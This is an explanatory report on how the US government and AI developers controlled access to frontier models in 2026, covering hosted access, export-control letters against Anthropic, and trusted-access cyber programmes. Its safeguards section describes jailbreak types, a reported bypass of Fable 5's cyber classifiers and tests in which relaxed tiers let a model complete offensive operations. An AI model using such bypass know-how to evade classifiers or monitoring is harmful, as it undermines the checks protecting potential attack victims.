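# Government control of access to frontier AI models, and how companies respond in public

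## What access to a frontier model means and who can cut it off

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks for users. Only a few companies build them. In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the new releases of November 2026.

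Until 2026, developers chose who could use their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) traces US officials' growing concern to Anthropic's warning early that year that its Mythos model was adept at finding software flaws, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders. Since then, the US government has used export controls, pre-release testing and customer lists agreed with developers to influence who gets a model and when. Accounts differ on how much control the government has. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the policy for the claim in its title, but a White House official told the same reporters that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

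In the report's central case, the US Commerce Department issued an order on 12 June 2026 requiring licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. An order like this can only work if users never have their own copy of the model.

### Weights and hosted access

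A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. To run the model, a computer converts the user's text into numbers and uses them with the weights to compute an answer. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can do this without the developer's permission or knowledge.

Most customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have hosted access, which means the weights stay on servers that belong to the developer or a cloud provider. The customer sends text through an app or a programming interface (API) and gets text back, and each request needs a new computation on those servers. The developer can therefore withdraw the model quickly by no longer answering requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic announced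 the shutdown the same day.

If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have stopped offering new downloads but done little else, because existing copies would have kept working. A government could still ban the use of those copies, but it would have to find and police each holder, whereas with a hosted model it can write to one company.

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download and run them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way in mid-June, under a licence that lets users copy and alter it. According to the National Law Review, the leading US models are closed and available through APIs that can be cut off, while the leading Chinese models can run on anyone's machines anywhere. Many people still use open-weight models through a hosted service because the hardware is expensive, but they can move to another host if that service closes.

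Even after access to a closed model is withdrawn, users keep the answers they have already received and the code they have built with them. Withdrawal also does not stop anyone who has stolen the weights.

### The chain from developer to user

Many people who use a frontier model never deal with its developer. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through its own apps and API, and through Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A business pays Anthropic or a cloud provider for access, then gives the model to its staff or builds it into a product, so the end user is an employee or a customer.

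Each party can cut off the ones below it:

- The developer can close one account or withdraw a model from everybody. On a cloud provider's machines it needs the provider's cooperation, so the timing can differ. In July Anthropic reopened its own services first and promised to restore the three clouds as quickly as possible.
- The cloud provider can close a customer's account or drop a model from its catalogue. It cannot go on selling a closed model that the developer has withdrawn.
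- The business customer can take the model away from its staff or remove the feature from its product.
- The end user can cut off nobody.

Cloud providers that sell a model sometimes influence the government's decisions about access to it. The June order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the cloud providers that sell Fable 5.

A government that wants to reach many users at once therefore has good reason to start with the model's developer, as the Commerce Department did. Its order covered foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it could comply at once only by cutting off everyone, which went further than the department had asked.

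Customers further down had no say in this. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, has sued the US government over the harm it says the loss of access did to its business, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers in its client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to consider whether they now need internal controls on the nationality of the people using AI tools. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, according to HSF Kramer. With such records, a developer could apply a later order to foreign users alone, which would make the order much less disruptive at home and perhaps easier to issue.

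### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Access also comes in degrees. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release with what it calls the strongest safeguards it has ever applied. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline. Classifiers, smaller AI systems running alongside the model, check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Monitoring searches past use for patterns of abuse, and is one reason Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to accept 30-day data retention. Only the effects of refusal training are in the weights, so a person who runs a downloaded model has no classifiers or monitoring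 unless they add their own. Further training can also undo the refusals.

The classifiers matter most for the June dispute. Anthropic says they allow plainly harmless cybersecurity requests and block plainly dangerous ones, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits. They also block requests that an attacker and a defender would word identically, such as a request to look for vulnerabilities in a piece of code. As a safety margin, they block some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

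A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets only as far as the safety margin and unlocks things that were probably harmless. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class, such as a wide range of offensive cyber tasks. Anthropic says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, and that every jailbreak reported until then was minor. The company also reports that researchers at the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found the model's safeguards extraordinarily strong. The public has that judgement from Anthropic; earlier in June, officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

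Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently build a model that nobody can jailbreak, and it expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. Classifiers make mistakes, and users can look for those mistakes by wording requests in ways the developer did not foresee. A stricter classifier catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the technique in the Amazon report. It blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. If a developer made a classifier strict enough, the model would be no use to the people who defend systems.

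Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, since the government had just restricted its product over a reported jailbreak. But it says it made the same point when it released Fable 5, three days before the order. The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms also applies to filters of every kind.

If some jailbreaks are inevitable, companies and governments need a way to judge how serious each one is, and the industry has not agreed on one. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how much skill and effort an attack would need, and how easily others could find the technique. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Without a shared scale, a company and a government can disagree about whether the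 same finding is a routine bug or a threat to national security.

### The public bodies involved

A small number of agencies recur in what follows.

- The US Commerce Department controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, inside the Commerce Department, as AI Law Wiki (2026) explains, and was the US AI Safety Institute until U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the change. By October 2026 it had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's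 *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, is under Sean Cairncross. Together with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials will answer to the two men.
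- The Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, coordinates the administration's AI strategy, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.
- The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Its access came into doubt in September, as Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* covers its return.
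- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

### Chronology, February to December 2026

Accounts of these months sometimes confuse two models. Anthropic showed Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April and released Mythos 5 on 9 June, together with Fable 5. HSF Kramer's note uses the name Mythos 5 for the April model. The end of the June order also has two dates, because the Commerce Department ended it on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) and Fable 5 returned the next day. The framework for pre-release review can't be dated from a public text, because Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in mid-October. The last entry comes from CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

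| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; the Defense Department designates the company a supply-chain risk | National Law Review |
| 26 March | A district court temporarily blocks parts of that action | National Law Review |
| 7 April | Anthropic unveils Mythos Preview to Glasswing partners | CNBC |
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | AI Law Wiki |
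| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary framework for pre-release review | HSF Kramer |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports that officials have told CAISI to pause its public reports | Gizmodo |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues the June order; Anthropic switches off both models for all customers | Anthropic |
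| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the administration approves | O'Brien |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department ends the June order | Digital Policy Alert |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide | Anthropic |
| 17 July | CNBC reports that the administration is choosing who gets the newest models | CNBC |
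| August | Congress begins to ask why CAISI has stopped publishing its test reports | AP |
| 25 September | ITPro relays reports that the UK institute will not get new OpenAI and Anthropic models to test | Kelly |
| Late September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House | MeriTalk |
| 4 October | Trump sets up the Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to make recommendations | MeriTalk |
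| 12 October | The Information reports that three CAISSI officials will move to the White House | CNA |
| 13 October | The framework for pre-release review is still unpublished | Conner |
| October | A British minister announces that the UK institute can test the latest models before release | NDTV Profit |
| 8 November | AP reports that CAISSI has no permanent head and that officials have asked its staff to report informally to a White House office | AP |
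| 19 November | Anthropic holds its initial public offering of shares | Zvi |
| 3 December | Officials and signatories of the accord set deadlines of 31 December and 31 January 2027 for the first controls | CNA |

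## Access limits that companies set themselves

On 7 April 2026, two months before the June order, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to members of Project Glasswing. No law or order required this limit. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could decline to serve anyone else.

### Staged release and structured access

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions over the next months and the full model that November, an approach that became known as staged release. Its weakness was that OpenAI could not take back the weights it had published at each stage.

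In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane used the term "structured access" for an arrangement in which the developer keeps the model's weights instead of releasing them, and people use the model within limits the developer sets. The developer can give different users different capabilities and change the terms later. A trusted-access programme works this way and also vets users.

### Project Glasswing

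The launch partners were mostly very large companies. Anthropic named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's documentation, as WaveSpeed quotes it, described access as invitation-only, with no self-serve sign-up.

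Anthropic wanted software owners to find and repair flaws before attackers could use later models to exploit them. According to its announcement, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company predicted that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers less committed to safety (Fortune, 2026).

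On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that losing control of these organisations' code would be catastrophic, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

Because Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, restricting the whole model also kept people outside the programme from using it for work unrelated to security.

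### One model under two names

Anthropic reduced that drawback on 9 June by releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. A week earlier, it had written that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but Fable 5's wide safety margin gave up much of the precision.

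Anthropic has kept the arrangement. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its product page for the November version, gives scores for both products on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the public loses very little on that test. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. For the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic gives only the Mythos score.

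Some customers use Mythos without being able to prompt it. In August Anthropic moved Claude Security, its tool for scanning source code, to Mythos 5 for enterprise customers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. These customers get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, which is harder to misuse than an open conversation with the model.

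### How a trusted-access programme works

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved security workers. On 6 October it merged the two into one programme with three tiers. The details below come from Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
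|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
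| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An applicant for access needs a paid plan. An organisation's administrator applies once for everyone in it and describes the team's work. Approval covers the organisation's own systems, and a firm that wants to use the model to serve clients needs separate approval for each service.

Individuals prove their identity with a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds these images, according to Anthropic. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they need evidence of competence, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and in-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions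 On Violative Cyber Content*, the security blogger Helton compares these checks to the "know your customer" rules under which banks identify account holders and watch for unusual behaviour.

Much of the checking relies on organisations attesting that they have controls such as multi-factor login and, for the upper tiers, background checks on staff. Anthropic can enforce some conditions itself. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds the user limit in one of the upper tiers, every workspace loses the extra access until the organisation is back within the limit.

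Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards around the model but does not change the model itself. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, remain in place, and life scientists have a separate verification programme. Some cyber activity, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, stays off limits in every tier.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested the tiers. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges that required a multi-stage cyber operation. Without programme access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34, which is about the rate it reaches without safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic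 Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

The Defense result is the most worrying because that tier is open to individuals, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The tier is meant for defenders, yet four complete operations got through. Anthropic ran the test itself, and ten challenges are too few to give a reliable rate, but the lowest tier clearly doesn't confine users to defence.

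**Logging.** Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff can review what the automated monitoring flags. The retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. Organisations that already have an exemption from retention may keep that exemption for internal use. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data on infrastructure they control while automated monitoring continues.

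**Withdrawal.** Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its September 2026 approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, limits the permission to one account and the uses the customer described. Anthropic may also remove access if the customer sells a service built on it without approval.

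### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has a comparable scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Applicants go through an identity check, which also runs on Persona. OpenAI also limited the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, and Google restricted the first release of Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's table of results for Mythos 5.2 lists OpenAI's cybersecurity score under GPT-6 Cyber and the other OpenAI scores under GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that OpenAI also separates a specialist product from the general one.

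Anthropic and OpenAI treat people who fail the check differently. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days. According to a support reply in the OpenAI community forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, OpenAI's scheme allowed no retries or appeals, and staff could neither override nor explain a result. Users in another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, report losing access they already had, and some say they moved to Anthropic. People who pass the check have little reason to post, so the threads don't show how common failures are.

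OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the government asked it to. To outsiders, such a limit can look the same as one the company chose.

### Bans by country and ownership

Developers also exclude whole countries. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in an excluded country. Without such a rule, a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore.

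A country ban is fairly simple to apply at sign-up, although people can disguise their location. Times of AI lists creating an account from an unsupported location among the reasons Anthropic closes accounts. A ban based on ownership is harder to apply, because a company's address and registration number do not show who controls it. Neither ban depends on a person's citizenship, so they were little help to Anthropic when the June order required it to exclude foreign nationals.

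Anthropic uses judgement as well as fixed rules in its cyber programme. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company says it considers the legal environment an applicant works in and the risk that somebody diverts the capability or compels the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, which could count against an American contractor as well as a foreign one.

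### The White House and Mythos Preview

Anthropic appears to have chosen the first Glasswing partners itself. In the weeks after the launch, government departments asked for access. The Treasury was among those that wanted it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes talks about using the model inside the federal government while the administration was also trying to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

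In late April Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report that an unnamed official confirmed to Bloomberg (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). The administration objected that more users meant more chances of misuse, and it feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos.

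David Sacks, who was advising the president on AI, was among those who thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking with the government about bringing in additional parties.

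Accounts differ on how firmly the White House opposed the plan. The Decoder reports that the White House rejected it, while a news report republished by Sarkari Forms says officials asked Anthropic to hold off. The commentary *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* points out that the White House issued no order and that Anthropic never claimed to be legally compelled. None of these accounts cites a statute as the basis for the request. According to MindStudio, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the episode the first known case of the US government restricting a new model's rollout on policy grounds. He has also described this way of working as "opaque and essentially lawless", a phrase that *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) uses in arguing for a settled procedure.

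Anthropic had practical reasons to go along. It was fighting the Pentagon in court and trying to repair relations with the rest of the government, which was also a customer for Mythos. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* treats both facts as leverage, but this is an inference. Anthropic may also have had its own doubts about expanding access quickly, because unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day the company announced the limited release.

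The expansion of 2 June added twice as many organisations as the plan the White House had opposed. Anthropic says the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government, but does not say that the government approved the list. So before June the White House influenced the timing, and perhaps the choice of organisations, without publicly citing any legal power to do so.

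Since October, Anthropic has openly collaborated with the government in reviewing every new applicant for Specialized Access, including applicants abroad. Anthropic does not explain on its help page whether the government can veto an applicant.

### What private gating achieves

The best evidence in favour is the number of flaws members have found. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger, because it surveyed only some of its partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

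Finding a flaw helps only once someone patches it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that over 9,300 patches have been released so far, or about 7% of the flaws found. The partners' reporting was incomplete, so the real share may be higher. But Anthropic itself wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The figures also don't show how many of these flaws the same teams would have found with the models already on sale.

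Restricting access to a model can only delay the wider availability of similar capabilities. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The break-in on announcement day showed that unauthorised people can gain access even when a company limits it to about 50 organisations.

### Who is left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had given access to about 200 organisations. According to Tech Jack Solutions, partners could not tell outsiders about the vulnerabilities they found until Anthropic relaxed the confidentiality terms in May. StateScoop reported that Anthropic separately offered US state and local governments credits for its public models.

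The October programme is much more open. Independent researchers can now get Mythos with Defense Access, but they still cannot get Red Team Access. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic is not yet taking applications for products that let a firm's own customers prompt the model.

A refused applicant has few remedies. Applicants whom Anthropic refuses can reapply, but its programme page describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. A refused firm may also have to compete with firms that Anthropic has admitted.

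Some people object that gating favours large companies. The April list supports this objection, because several launch partners sell software or security services and could use the model to improve their products while smaller rivals could not. Existing Glasswing members also moved into the highest tier in October without fresh approval for the models they already used. Anthropic says it chose organisations by how many people an attack on their code would harm, and widely used code often belongs to large companies. That explains the choice of Microsoft and the Linux Foundation well enough, but the partners still have a commercial advantage, which Anthropic could lessen by publishing how it ranked the candidates.

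Critics also call the restriction marketing, since a company that says its product is too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. Anthropic did have something to gain, because it was considering raising money at the time, partly to pay for the computing power to run Mythos, according to The Next Web. But there is evidence of the model's abilities beyond Anthropic's own claims. The National Security Agency used Mythos, and other departments wanted it even while the administration was fighting Anthropic. Anthropic also gave up sales by holding the model back, and it now says it developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly. A restriction can be good publicity and still be justified, so a better test is whether the company loosens it as its safeguards improve, as Anthropic did between April and October.

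## Export controls used to restrict a model

In April, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan for wider access to Mythos without publicly citing any law. The June order, by contrast, relied on two provisions of export-control law, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the order before any court ruled on it, so nobody yet knows whether the law gives the government this power.

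### How an is-informed letter works

US export controls cover goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. Congress authorised these controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter usually starts with a published list of controlled items and checks whether sending a given item to a given country requires a licence. Some rules also apply to unlisted items, for instance when the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for a prohibited purpose.

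In an is-informed letter, BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a stated activity. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has fairly regularly sent American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment such letters, requiring licences for sales to particular Chinese customers. Broader public restrictions often followed.

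The letter of 12 June used the same tool on a far larger scale. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before any export of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States (a deemed export).

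Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal. That procedure suits a manufacturer that knows its foreign customers by name, but Anthropic said it had released its model to hundreds of millions of people.

### The two legal grounds

The first ground, section 744.22 of the EAR, comes from a January 2021 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) traces the section to an instruction in ECRA to control, among other things, what Americans do in connection with foreign military intelligence services. Paragraph (a) forbids a company to export an item without a licence if it knows the item is for military-intelligence use in certain countries. The bureau's 2024 copy of the text lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and two further groups of countries.

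Under paragraph (b), BIS can require a licence by notice, regardless of what the exporter knows, when it sees an unacceptable risk that somebody will use an item for military intelligence in one of those countries or divert it there. BIS can give this notice to a single company or publish it for everyone, according to PocketLaw's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*.

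The second ground, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The two legal grounds have different weaknesses. Section 744.22(b) lets the department act quickly by private letter, but it concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries. Section 4817 deals with whole technologies, so it fits a worldwide restriction better. But four members of the House of Representatives argued, in a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), that it requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department can treat something as an emerging technology. If the case had gone to judgment, a court might have had to decide whether the department could combine the speed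 of the first provision with the breadth of the second.

### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

The letter arrived three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which the government considered a serious threat. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, which would mean that officials changed their minds within days.

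The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an unnamed official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic said that the finding was narrow and that the government had not provided detailed written support for its concern. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have asked for a withdrawal without giving Anthropic evidence it found convincing.

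The letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but it gave no facts to support this finding and did not say what those users would do with them. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a client note from Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government over the order.

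On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The next day Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined them. Lutnick was holding regular calls with the company, according to a Reuters source.

### The letters of 26 and 30 June

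Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, removed the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5. The exemption covered the organisations listed in the letter's Annex A, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Lutnick's finding that appropriate safeguards were in place, but adds that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, describes the beneficiaries as major US companies and government agencies.

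Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction, and officials may have cared most about who the users were. A listed utility or bank is a known organisation that the government can hold to account, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The jailbreak is a weaker explanation, because Fable 5 has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which can do the same work without one.

For a few days, the government held a list, Annex A, of organisations that could use a commercial product without a licence, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". Before June, only Anthropic had held such a list.

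On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both models. In his letter, he recorded Anthropic's three commitments, on security risks, release standards and reports of malicious activity, and reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. S&P Global (2026) calls this a partial reversal, but Spencer Fane, which quotes the letter, describes a formal withdrawal, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

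### A Canadian engineer at a New York bank

Suppose a Canadian software engineer works in New York for a bank incorporated in the United States. Whether the first letter covered her depends on the term "foreign person", which some reports describe wrongly.

ECRA's definition of "foreign person", in the copy on the trade-law site CustomsMobile, excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and "protected individuals", a category that includes refugees and people with asylum. HEAL Security's article says that the order covered non-citizen employees of Anthropic, which is too broad because some non-citizens fall under these exclusions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the definition excludes "lawful residents", which excludes too many people, because someone on a work visa lives in the country lawfully and is still a foreign person.

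The table shows when Anthropic needed a licence to give her access, assuming that hosted access counts as an export at all.

| Her position | Letter of 12 June | Letter of 26 June | Letter of 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work visa, using Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence |
| Work visa, using Mythos 5, bank in Annex A | Licence needed | No licence | No licence |
| Work visa, using Mythos 5, bank not in Annex A | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence |
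| Green card, using either model | No licence | No licence | No licence |

She had less access in practice than the table suggests. After the shutdown on 12 June, neither she nor her American colleagues could use either model, whatever her immigration status. After 26 June, the whole team could have had Mythos 5 if the bank was in Annex A. If she had then moved to a bank outside the annex, it could not have given her the model. The exemption referred to employees, so a foreign contractor working at the listed bank but employed by another firm may not have qualified. From 1 July she could use Fable 5 again, while access to Mythos 5 again depended on Anthropic's own programme.

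Anthropic would have had to check people's locations as well as their nationalities. Under the deemed-export rule, giving a Canadian bank employee controlled technology in New York counts as exporting it to Canada. If she spent a month in the bank's Toronto office, giving her access there would be an ordinary export. An American colleague in Toronto might also have needed a licence, because the first letter covered any destination worldwide as well as any foreign person.

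The letter bound Anthropic and did not mention the bank, but a bank's internal tools may send an employee's request to a model without her knowing which one. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace which models their tools use, including through automatic upgrades to the newest model, and to keep records of when they cut access.

### Is a model "technology"?

Lawyers raised three main objections to the order. The first concerns whether a model counts as "technology" under ECRA, which defines the term as information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item, such as instructions for making a missile part. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the June letter never identified the item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The firm adds that Commerce had never before treated a model itself,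 as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition does contain the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly refers to something else.

The government's safest reply would be that export law covers the model's weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the cleanest fit for export law, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving a foreign person access to them is probably a release of technology. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

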